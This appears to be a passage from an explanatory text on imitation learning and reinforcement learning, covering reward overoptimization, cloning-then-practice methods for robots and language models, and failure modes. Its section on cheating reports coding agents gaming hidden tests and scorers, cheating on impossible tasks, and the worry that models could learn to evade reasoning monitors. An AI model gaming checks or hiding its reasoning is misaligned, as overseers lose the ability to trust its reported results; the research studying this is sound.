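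The problem persists without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices. Using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, they found that the same formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact shape.

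#### How much do more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Under their rule, the highest gain the proxy can support grows only with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

Their argument treats training as picking the best item from a list. Suppose the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons includes at most $2M$ different answers, and tells the learner nothing about the rest. The best it can do is find the top answer among those $2M$, and the top of a large sample from a bell curve rises very slowly as the sample grows. If only a share $p$ of the answers is relevant to a given question, and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy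 may use up, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Even if every answer is relevant to every question, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow at most 5.2. The first 600 comparisons therefore add far more than the next 600.

The bound also suggests when to stop optimising. Extra divergence is useful only while $K$ is smaller than the logarithm, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies at most about 0.7 more divergence. In best-of-n sampling, that means at most about twice as many answers to choose from. A designer who doubles her data and then optimises ten times as hard will probably over-optimise.

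To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better when the smallest proxy learned from noisy judgements. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for the larger proxies. The experiment is strong evidence of diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

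The judge was a model, so its errors were simpler than people's. Aouad and colleagues also used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing answers that approximates reinforcement learning, rather than training policies on the proxies. They fixed all the comparisons before optimisation began, as in the Atari runs where the players found loopholes. Comparisons collected during training can target the answers that the current policy favours, including those that the proxy overrates, so they may well help more than this rule predicts. A designer with a fixed number of human judgements should therefore probably save some for later in training.

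## Starting from demonstrations and improving with a sparse reward

It is much easier to check whether a peg is in its hole than to write a formula that rewards each step leading up to it. A person watching the robot can press a key after each successful attempt, which gives a usable reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. An untrained arm almost never earns a 1, but a cloned policy that succeeds even three times in ten gets a useful mix of ones and zeros from its first hour of practice. Many recent systems therefore clone demonstrations first and then practise with a sparse reward.

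### The demonstrator's ceiling

The reason to continue after cloning lies in the training formula. If $\pi^*$ is the teacher's policy, the average log loss in a given state is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^*}\big[-\log \pi(a \mid x)\big] = \mathcal{H}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \text{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term of the loss is the teacher's unpredictability, which training can't change. The second is zero only when the policy gives every action the same probability as the teacher does. A policy that avoids one of the teacher's mistakes therefore has a higher loss than one that copies the mistake, and more demonstrations only bring the policy closer to the teacher. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) call this the imitation ceiling in *RL-100*.

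A clone can outperform its teacher when the teacher's mistakes are random. Suppose she gets each step of the ten-step lock right 90% of the time, so she opens it in 35% of episodes. A clone that reproduces her probabilities also opens it in 35%. But a clone that always takes its most probable action opens the lock every time, because the correct action is the one she takes most often at every step. Discarding her failed demonstrations would also work, since a successful demonstration on this lock contains no wrong actions.

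Neither trick removes a mistake she makes every time or shows a better method she doesn't know. Slowness is a common example with robots. Lei and colleagues point out that remote control adds delays and encourages slow, cautious movements, so a clone will be slow too. A small penalty for each step gives the robot an incentive to finish sooner, which the recordings don't provide.

### Go with human games and without them

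The best-known example is AlphaGo (2016), DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It began with a network trained on about 30 million positions from strong players' games, which learned to predict the player's move 57% of the time. The network then trained by playing earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The improved network beat the original in 80% of their games. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations, and beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1.

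The search still worked better with candidate moves from the cloned network than with those from the improved network, perhaps because people consider a wider variety of promising moves. The improved network's games were more useful for training a separate network to estimate who was winning.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. It started from random play, and after three days of training it won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games for comparison. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

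A robot arm may still need demonstrations. Go has a perfect simulator and an unambiguous winner, and self-play keeps wins and losses about equally common. AlphaGo Zero's search also gave its network a target at every move, so the training signal was much denser than one result per game. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. An arm that attempted one insertion every 30 seconds would need more than four and a half years to make that many attempts.

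### Four ways to combine the two

#### Continue from the clone

The simplest method copies the cloned network into the learner and carries on with reinforcement learning. But the learner can quickly lose the skill it starts with. Many algorithms also train a critic, a network that estimates action values, and cloning doesn't provide one. A new critic starts with random estimates and rates some bad actions highly, and the policy then moves towards them. To prevent this, designers often keep the cloning loss as part of the policy's objective:

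$$L(\theta) = -Q\big(s, \pi_\theta(s)\big) + \lambda\,\lVert \pi_\theta(s_E) - a_E \rVert^2$$

Here $s$ comes from the learner's own experience, and $s_E$ and $a_E$ are a state and action from a demonstration. If $\lambda$ is too small, the policy forgets what it learned from the teacher, but if $\lambda$ stays too large, the demonstrations again limit how well the policy can perform. Some methods lower $\lambda$ automatically as the learner's own actions begin to appear better than the clone's.

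#### Keep the demonstrations in memory

Vecerik and colleagues stored demonstrations in the same memory as the robot's own experience. Todd Hester and colleagues did the same for Atari games in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2018), usually called DQfD. Their learner trains on the demonstrations alone before it starts playing. After that, new attempts overwrite old ones in the memory, but the demonstrations stay permanently.

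A demonstration shows what happened after the player's action and provides no evidence about the alternatives, so the learner could easily overrate an action that nobody tried. DQfD therefore adds a penalty on the demonstrated states:

$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E, a)\big] - Q(s, a_E)$$

The margin $\ell$ is 0 for the player's action $a_E$ and 0.8 for every other action. If the player's action has an estimated value of 5 and an untried one has 7, the penalty is $7 + 0.8 - 5 = 2.8$, and training raises the first estimate and lowers the second. If the untried action has an estimate of 4 instead, the penalty is zero.

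Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 games, with three to 12 demonstrated episodes for each. Over the first million steps, it scored higher in 41 of the games than a strong learner that had no demonstrations, which needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The demonstrations saved a great deal of early practice, but DQfD beat the best demonstration it had seen in only 14 games.

#### Start near the end

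Tim Salimans and Richard Chen (2018) used a single recording of Montezuma's Revenge to choose where each episode started. They began with a saved state shortly before the end of the recording, so the learner had little left to do before the next reward. Once it matched the player's score from there often enough, they moved the starting point further back, and continued until it could play from the beginning.

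This resembles the curriculum of shorter locks, except that the curriculum comes from the recording and the learner masters the last step first. At about four guesses per step, the ten-step lock takes about 40 attempts. The learner doesn't copy the player's actions, so it can find better ones. It scored 74,500, higher than any published result at the time.

This method needs a simulator that can return to any saved state. On a real robot, another policy can perform the first part of the task and then hand control to the learner, as in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*. The handover happens earlier as the learner improves.

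#### Let the clone suggest actions

Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (IBRL), keep the clone as a separate network that never changes. At each step, the clone and the learner each propose an action, and the robot takes whichever one the critic rates higher. The same choice appears in the critic's training target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \{a_{\text{IL}},\, a_{\text{RL}}\}} Q(s', a')$$

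where $a_{\text{IL}}$ is the clone's proposal for the next state and $a_{\text{RL}}$ is the learner's. At first the clone often has the better suggestion. As the learner improves, the critic picks the learner's actions more often, and nobody has to set a schedule for $\lambda$. The two networks can also have different designs, which turned out to matter. The image network that was best at cloning did poorly when Hu and colleagues used it for reinforcement learning.

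The critic may underrate the best action from the beginning. If the robot always takes the higher-rated action, it may then never try the best one, and the estimate will never improve. A softer version chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$. With $\beta = 10$ and estimates of 0.6 and 0.4, the robot takes the lower-rated action about 12% of the time. Hu and colleagues found that the softer version helped when the learner received exact positions but was unnecessary with camera images.

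### Practice on a real arm

Hu and colleagues compared IBRL with two alternatives, one that filled half of each training batch with demonstrations and one that continued training from a clone with an added cloning loss. On four simulated tasks with three scripted demonstrations each, IBRL learned all four within 40,000 samples, and the continued clone did about as well. They also tested a harder task, fitting a square nut over a peg, with 50 human demonstrations. Only IBRL solved it from camera images within 500,000 samples, while the other methods stayed below 60% success. Part of this lead came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the policy network during training. The alternatives also improved with dropout but still did worse than IBRL.

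IBRL was also trained on real robot arms, with a program to detect success and a person to reset the scene. The hardest task was hanging a cloth on a hook. A policy cloned from 30 demonstrations succeeded in 65% of 20 trials. After 30,000 environment steps, or about two hours of training, IBRL reached 85%. The other two methods reached 15% and 35%, which was worse than the cloned policy.

The gap between 65% and 85% is only four trials, so chance could explain it. IBRL's results on two easier tasks are clearer. After 10,000 steps, it opened a drawer every time, while the others succeeded at most 15% of the time. When a foam block started at the edge of the camera's view, a position absent from the demonstrations, IBRL picked it up in 95% of trials and the clone in none.

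Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, argue that IBRL's weak point is its critic, which starts with random estimates and so can't yet tell which proposal is better. Their method, Q2RL, builds a first critic out of the clone. It assumes that the teacher takes better actions more often, as maximum-entropy methods do, and solves for the action values:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = V(s) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{BC}}(a \mid s) + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}\big[\pi_{\text{BC}}(\cdot \mid s)\big]$$

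$V(s)$ is the clone's average return from that state, which the robot measures by running the clone for a few dozen episodes or more. The other terms come from the clone's probabilities. With $\alpha = 1$, an action twice as likely under the clone as another gets a value 0.7 higher. One copy of this critic stays fixed and scores the clone's proposals, while a second copy scores the learner's proposals and improves with practice.

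Q2RL was tested on a peg task and two harder tasks. The table shows success over 20 trials for the best saved version of each policy.

| Task | Demonstrations for the clone | Clone | IBRL | Q2RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 50 | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| Picking up a pipe and fitting it | 100 | 20% | 0% | 75% |
| Packing two parts, with changed bins | 50 | 35% | 0% | 70% |

The robot practised for no more than 2.5 hours on any task. An operator signalled each success and handled the resets. The packing demonstrations had one part in each bin, but the test had two, which reduced the clone's success rate from 95% to 35%. Practice recovered a little over half of that loss.

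IBRL's two scores of zero probably understate how well it works. Dodeja and colleagues ran it with a simpler image network than its creators used, and they note that the original version had learned a simulated task on which theirs failed. Q2RL's 20 successes in 20 trials could be partly luck, since a policy that fails one time in ten would do as well about 12% of the time. Picking the best saved version makes such luck more likely. Q2RL was also safer while learning the peg task. IBRL twice pressed so hard on the board that the arm shut down, and Q2RL never did.

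The way a policy is cloned from demonstrations can affect how much reinforcement learning improves it. A policy cloned from very few demonstrations may repeat the recorded actions so consistently that it rarely tries anything else. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) instead trains the policy to vary its actions where the demonstrations leave it unclear what the teacher would do. With ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot, reinforcement learning improved an ordinary clone's success rate by 10% and this policy's by 30%. The more varied policy was no worse than the ordinary clone before reinforcement learning.

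### Larger robots and longer jobs

Lei and colleagues trained robots on eight tasks, including pouring, folding towels and juicing oranges. The better of two imitation methods had an average success rate of 67.8%. Their own system also began by imitating people, but then it repeatedly made a batch of attempts and trained on the recordings before starting the next batch. This raised the average to 91.8%. After a short final stage of continuous practice, the system succeeded in all 1,000 trials across the eight tasks.

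For most tasks, the main reward came when a person pressed a key after a success. The designers added small penalties for taking time and for jerky movement, so the reward wasn't purely sparse, but these penalties gave the robot little information about how to do the task. On one task the robot succeeded 250 times in a row, which is fairly good evidence for a failure rate below about 1.2%. On several tasks, it finished as fast as skilled operators or faster.

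The robotics company Physical Intelligence applied the same sequence to a much larger model. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, started with a vision-language-action model pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They trained it further on demonstrations of each job and then let it practise. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a failed attempt ends with a large extra penalty. A second network uses the camera images to predict the return, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left.

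The difference between prediction and outcome shows which actions helped. This difference is called the advantage:

$$A = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the network predicts that a shirt will take another 100 steps. Fifty steps later, it predicts only 30 more. The advantage is $-50 - 30 + 100 = 20$, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. The software labels each action "positive" or "negative" depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold, and trains the policy to predict actions given the label. When the trained policy controls the robot, the label is always "positive", which requests actions like the better ones in the training data. The training is still supervised, but it uses the robot's own attempts as well as people's.

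The model had already trained on demonstrations of each job, so comparing its performance before and after practice isolates the effect of practice. On folding varied laundry and making espresso, practice more than doubled throughput, the number of successful jobs per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate. The success rate for folding T-shirts and shorts was already close to its maximum, but the robot still became faster. We would expect this from the imitation ceiling, since the robot had learned its pace from the demonstrations as well as how to fold.

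| Job | Practice per round | Human corrections | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts on four robots | None | 50% more throughput |
| Cardboard boxes | 960 attempts | In 360 of the attempts | Twice the throughput |
| One T-shirt, collar up | 600 attempts | None | 97% success |

Amin and colleagues report the number of attempts rather than robot hours. If every attempt ran to its time limit, a round of practice would take about 17 robot hours for T-shirts and shorts and 160 for boxes. The box-folding robot's throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second, so a designer who stopped after the first would have concluded that practice didn't work. People also had to judge every attempt and reset the scene. They could step in to prevent large mistakes, but their corrections did little to improve details such as speed.

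Practice can also use feedback other than a success label. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) took its feedback from a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras will see next, and raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. *ReinforceGen* (2025) did the extra training in simulation, based on ten human demonstrations. Its policy succeeded in 70% of 20 real trials, 2.8 times the rate of the imitation baseline.

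### Worked answers and checked answers

Training a language model on worked solutions is behaviour cloning. If a program can check the final answer, the model can also learn from a sparse reward. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) tested these two kinds of training in several orders.

One version, R1-Zero, went straight from general pretraining to reinforcement learning. It earned rewards for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, because the reward didn't cover readability or language consistency. R1-Zero still started from imitation, since pretraining teaches a model to imitate an enormous amount of human text.

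For the full R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of readable worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning. It collected about 600,000 correct reasoning samples from the resulting model and added 200,000 non-reasoning examples. It then trained the base model again on all of them and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. This version reached 79.8% on AIME and wrote more readable answers.

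The ranking was different for smaller models. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0%. The same base model trained only on the 800,000 collected examples reached 72.6%. Imitation did much better here, but the teacher being imitated had itself learned by trial and error.

Problems with reliable, checkable answers are scarce, so a developer who wants a good small model has to decide which model to train on them. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares two options. The first trains a 1.7-billion-parameter student on the problems directly. The second trains an 8-billion-parameter teacher on them, then has the student imitate the teacher's written answers and finally learn from the teacher's token scores through on-policy distillation.

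| How the student learned | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the problems | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| From a teacher that had not practised on them | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| From a practised teacher, written answers only | 76.0% | 22.4% |
| From a practised teacher, token scores only | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| From a practised teacher, both | 79.3% | 25.2% |

Students taught by a bigger teacher that had not practiced on the problems did worse than students trained directly with reinforcement learning. The same happened with a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student. The gain from combining written answers with token scores is less certain, because the combination beat token scores alone by 1.7 points, only about twice the standard error of each result.

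A sparse reward could also improve the student after imitation. When Sang and colleagues trained the student to imitate the teacher on half of the problems, it scored 75.4% on MATH-500. Reinforcement learning on the other half raised this to 78.5%, while the same amount of extra training on the first half gave 75.7%. The student trained by reinforcement learning on all the problems, without a teacher, reached only 75.9%, so the same reward was more useful after imitation.

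These comparisons hold the number of problems fixed but not the amount of computing, and training the teacher takes extra computing. The practised teacher also scored 88.4%, well above any of its students, so a developer who can run the larger model would get better results by using it directly.

### What would the peg cost?

The measured results allow a rough estimate of what the peg task requires. Suppose the goal is 95% success and the first policy, cloned from 50 demonstrations, succeeds 70% of the time, as in Dodeja and colleagues' experiment.

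The designer could simply record more demonstrations. Under the most favourable conditions Foster and colleagues describe, the failure rate is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, so reducing it from 30% to 5% takes 300 demonstrations. At one minute each, including resets, they take five hours of robot time.

Or she could keep the 50 demonstrations and let the robot practise. Q2RL's system took about 13,000 actions an hour, and its peg policy needed roughly two hours of robot time, including the clone's test runs. Someone would have to judge about 300 attempts in that time. Recording the demonstrations brings the total robot time to about three hours.

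Learning a reward from comparisons or writing a dense one by hand would take longer if the arm started untrained. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for simulated robots, and the table below uses the same number. All the engineering hours and prices in the table are guesses, as are the robot hours for these two methods.

| Method | Demonstrations ($1 each) | Robot hours ($50) | Judgements ($0.10) | Engineer's hours ($100) | Total |
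|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 300 | 5 | 0 | 8 | $1,350 |
| Cloning, then a sparse reward | 50 | 3 | 300 | 16 | $1,830 |
| Reward learned from comparisons | 0 | 50 | 700 | 24 | $4,970 |
| Hand-written dense reward | 0 | 50 | 0 | 40 | $6,500 |

The $1 for a demonstration pays for the operator, and the robot's time is in the next column. At these prices, cloning is cheapest, because the extra 250 demonstrations cost less than eight more hours of an engineer's time. Changing one price at a time gives these turning points:

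- If a demonstration costs more than about $2.90, practice with a sparse reward becomes cheapest. Above about $64, for instance when only a rare specialist can do the task, comparisons do.
- If an engineer's hour costs less than $40, practice is cheapest.
- If a robot hour costs more than $290, practice is also cheapest, because recording 300 demonstrations occupies the robot for longer.
- No price for a judgement changes the choice while the others stay the same. But if demonstrations cost $5, practice is cheapest only while a judgement costs less than about $1.80. A success that takes a minute under a microscope to confirm could cost more than that.

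The number of demonstrations is more uncertain than any of the prices. If the failure rate falls only with the square root of that number, cloning needs 1,800 demonstrations and costs $4,100. If the failure rate levels off above 5%, no number of demonstrations is enough. She can find out which case she is in by running the earlier test, which trains on only part of her data.

She should also consider how often she will reuse the software. If the same engineering work can be used for ten similar sockets, its cost per socket falls to a tenth. Cloning then costs $630 per socket, and practice costs $390.

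A stricter target also favours practice. Even under the favourable rule, reaching 99% by cloning would take 1,500 demonstrations and cost $3,550 in total. For the same money, the robot could practise for about 26 hours beyond the two it needed to reach 95%, with someone judging every attempt.

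## How imitators and reward-trained systems fail

A robot rewarded by an operator's key press learns to do whatever makes the operator press the key. That is usually putting a peg in a hole, but if the operator's camera can't see the bottom of the hole, a peg wedged halfway down may earn the same reward. A robot trained to imitate the operator has no incentive to wedge the peg, but it may copy the operator's movements without reacting to what prompted them. Both robots can do very well on the measure used to train them, so the designer needs other tests to find these faults.

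### Why a better learner exploits a flaw more

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a flawed reward as a mixture,

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

where $q$ is how acceptable an answer really is, $s$ is some other feature that happens to raise the score, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the truth. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $s$ is length. A concise answer with a quality of 0.6 and a length of 0 scores 0.48. A padded answer with a quality of 0.5 and a length of 1 scores 0.60. The reward is mostly right, but it prefers the worse answer.

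The harm from a flawed reward depends on how hard training optimises it. Developers often penalise a language model for moving away from its starting point. If $\lambda$ is the strength of that penalty and $r$ is an answer's reward, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(r/\lambda)$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reward favours padding, and 1% of the model's answers are padded at the start. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the share rises to about 3%. At 0.05 it is 10%, at 0.02 it is 80%, and at 0.01 it is over 99%. The reward is the same in every case, and most of the increase happens between 0.05 and 0.02.

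A more capable learner can also exploit flaws that a weaker one can't. If an exploit takes a precise series of moves, a clumsy learner never finds it, and the flaw does no harm.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, blood-glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They mainly varied the size of the policy's network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the flawed one rose. In four of those five, the fall was abrupt and the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour.

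The clearest case involves cars joining a motorway. The designer wants short journeys, but the reward is based on average speed. Small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. If 20 cars travel at 27 metres per second during a merge, stopping one so that the other 19 can travel at 30 raises the average to 28.5, but the stopped car never completes its journey.

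Other cases, such as the glucose simulation, are more debatable. There, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk further but used more insulin. The researchers counted this as a failure because their true reward was the patient's expected cost. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit is worth at most about 4,200 units. Many patients would pay more than that to avoid a dangerous episode. The motorway result doesn't depend on how cost is weighed against health.

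Pan and colleagues also found that the flawed and true rewards usually had a strong positive correlation, even for policies that exploited the difference between them. A designer who checks that her reward tracks the task metric on ordinary behaviour would therefore get no warning. The researchers tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. One detector ranked a bad epidemic policy as more suspicious than a good one 88% of the time, but did so only 57% of the time on one of the traffic tasks, where guessing would give 50%.

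### Cheating in current models

Coding agents now provide the main examples of reward hacking. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers train and test them mostly on real programming problems, which count as solved when the code passes a hidden set of tests. An agent can therefore earn the reward by fixing the program or by exploiting a weakness in the tests. The study found that models differ in how often they hack the reward and how far they go, and that some continue even after recognising that they are in a test environment.

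*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gives early figures for how often OpenAI's o3 cheated. On one large set of tasks, it cheated in 0.7% of runs. On a second set, about AI research, cheating was more than 43 times as common, or roughly 30% of runs, and on one task it happened every time. In the second set, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which may have both suggested cheating and made it easier. METR notes that those tasks were also harder and ran in different software, so the visible scorer may not fully explain the difference.

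By June 2026, models' cheating was distorting measurements of their abilities. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with 50% success. METR defined cheating as gaining from bugs in the test environment or from strategies the task forbids. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs that involved cheating.

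| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

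*SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding agents cheat less, the opposite of what one might infer from Pan and colleagues. It compares each program's score on tests the agent could see with its score on tests it couldn't. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests. Even the best models scored lower on the hidden tests, but the gap was smaller for stronger models.

The two results are compatible. Pan and colleagues changed the learner and kept the flawed reward, while SpecBench compares finished models whose developers trained them in different ways. A weak model may also fail hidden tests because it wrote a brittle program, not because it found a loophole. SpecBench does show that visible tests hardly separate good programs from bad ones once every agent can pass them.

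Training seems to matter at least as much as ability. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. We would expect this if imitation discourages exploits, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a single model that differs from the others in many ways.

A test can find no cheating because it was too short. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played series of text games that contained a loophole. They often played several games before finding the loophole, and after using it once, they almost always used it again. This pattern comes from three of the five models, with 20 runs each, because the other two never cheated during screening.

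Evaluators have several ways to catch reward hacking. One is to run a second, stricter scorer that is not used in training, as in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026). If 80% of programs pass the ordinary scorer and 65% pass the strict one, the 15% that pass only the ordinary scorer need a closer look. Another is to set problems with no honest solution, so that every pass is a cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a set of second-hand notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's cheating rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5%, or 20% with a prompt that discouraged cheating. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the notes give 45% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks in a graphical interface, however, they give Opus 4.6 a higher cheating rate with this kind of prompt (31.6%) than without it (24%), so an instruction not to cheat is an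 unreliable safeguard.

Evaluators can also read the model's written reasoning. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes tests in which models received clues. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect this from the text. This only works while models reason openly. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR added that it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to evade the monitors.

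### The brake light

Imitators have a different characteristic failure, which is to treat something that only predicts the demonstrator's action as its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on, because the light predicts braking extremely well in the recordings, even though it is an effect of braking.

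Suppose the driver makes one stop in every 400 video frames and holds the brake for 20 of them. A policy that brakes only if the light was already on gets two frames wrong, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it. Its accuracy is 99.5% on both the training data and held-back demonstrations. On the road it never brakes, because the light comes on only after the policy brakes. Unlike compounding error, this failure can happen without gradual drift away from the demonstrations. Recording more of the same driving doesn't help, because the light predicts the brake just as well in the new recordings.

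De Haan and colleagues added the teacher's previous action to what the learner could see in two simple control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Clones trained with this extra information predicted the teacher's actions almost perfectly in demonstrations held out of training, but they either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as clones trained without it or never did. In Pong, the clone that could see the number predicted the teacher's actions better than the clone that couldn't, but it played worse.

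Dequan Wang and colleagues compared driving policies in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that saw the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better, but the one without this information covered 86% more distance and needed fewer than half as many interventions. It also had about half as many collisions, though this difference is less certain because collisions varied so much between runs.

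*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) addresses a related fault called the inertia problem. In the recordings, a stopped car is nearly always still stopped a moment later, so a model trained to imitate them can learn not to accelerate at low speed and stay stopped after the light turns green.

De Haan and colleagues repair the imitator in two stages. First they train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it learns a policy for every subset. Then they run it with different subsets and keep the inputs that go with high returns. The 30 inputs they used for Pong have over a billion subsets, so the software estimates how much each input contributes instead of trying them all. On the two control tasks, tens of episodes were enough to find the right inputs. In Pong, the method kept the ball and the paddles and dropped the number. The repair does require a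 small amount of reward information, in the form of a score for each episode.

Having the teacher correct the learner's own attempts should also help, because the teacher will say "brake" in front of a pedestrian even when the light is off. In these experiments, asking the teacher worked on the control tasks but not on the Atari games.

A learned reward can go wrong in the same way. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes tests on three robot tasks in which reward models relied on the wrong features even after training on many human comparisons. If every clip that people preferred also shows the arm on the left of the screen, no one can tell from the comparisons whether people liked the arm's position or something else in the clips.

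### Copied faults and copied manners

Even a clone that reads the right cues will copy the teacher's mistakes, and it can perform worse than the teacher. Paul Christiano gives an example in the Arbital post *Against mimicry*. A person stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, so it can't match the person's successful attempts, but it can knock the blocks over exactly as the person does.

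The person never stacks blocks slowly, so a slow success is an outcome she never produces. If training minimises the reverse KL divergence between the robot's outcomes and hers, even a small chance of slow success makes the divergence infinite, while failing every time gives $\ln 20$, or about 3. By this measure, the best imitator is a robot that always fails. A classifier of the kind GAIL uses would also push the robot towards failure, because it could tell a slow success from the person's fast ones. Real systems compare single actions more often than whole outcomes, which makes such a complete failure less likely. But a robot that can't match the person still has to depart from her behaviour somewhere, and the training formula doesn't account for which departures matter.

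A language model that copies its teacher's style but not its accuracy can also fool people. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained smaller open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were close to ChatGPT's, but the models had hardly improved on tasks that the training answers didn't cover.

The 2023 study's result was partly due to its data, since imitating collected answers taught DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model more maths than reinforcement learning did. An imitator can become competent if the recordings contain the steps that produce competence and it starts out capable enough to follow them. The study is still a good reason not to judge an imitator by whether people like its answers.

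### Memorising and forgetting

The title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) states the best-known claim about this difference. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which for a language model means cloning written answers. The researchers trained models on an arithmetic card game and on navigation through city streets, then tested them with changed rules or images. In the card game, a jack might count as 10 in training and 11 in the test. Reinforcement learning improved results on the changed versions, while models that had cloned answers tended to apply the old rule.

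The study's reinforcement learning started from a model already trained to imitate answers, because the model needed that training to produce answers in a stable format. The result therefore concerns which training signal should come last, and isn't a recommendation to skip imitation.

A reply, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), accepts the gap but looks for its cause in the training data, and tries to close it by filtering the examples the model clones. It also cites cases where cloning a stronger model's answers matched or beat reinforcement learning. This correction is plausible because a cloned answer that applies one fixed rule doesn't show that the rule could change. The two methods also rarely train on the same text, because reinforcement learning uses answers the model wrote itself.

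That difference also seems to explain why cloning makes models forget more. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared models that had learned a new task equally well through cloning or reinforcement learning. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old skills, and models forgot more the further their behaviour on the new task had moved from their original behaviour.

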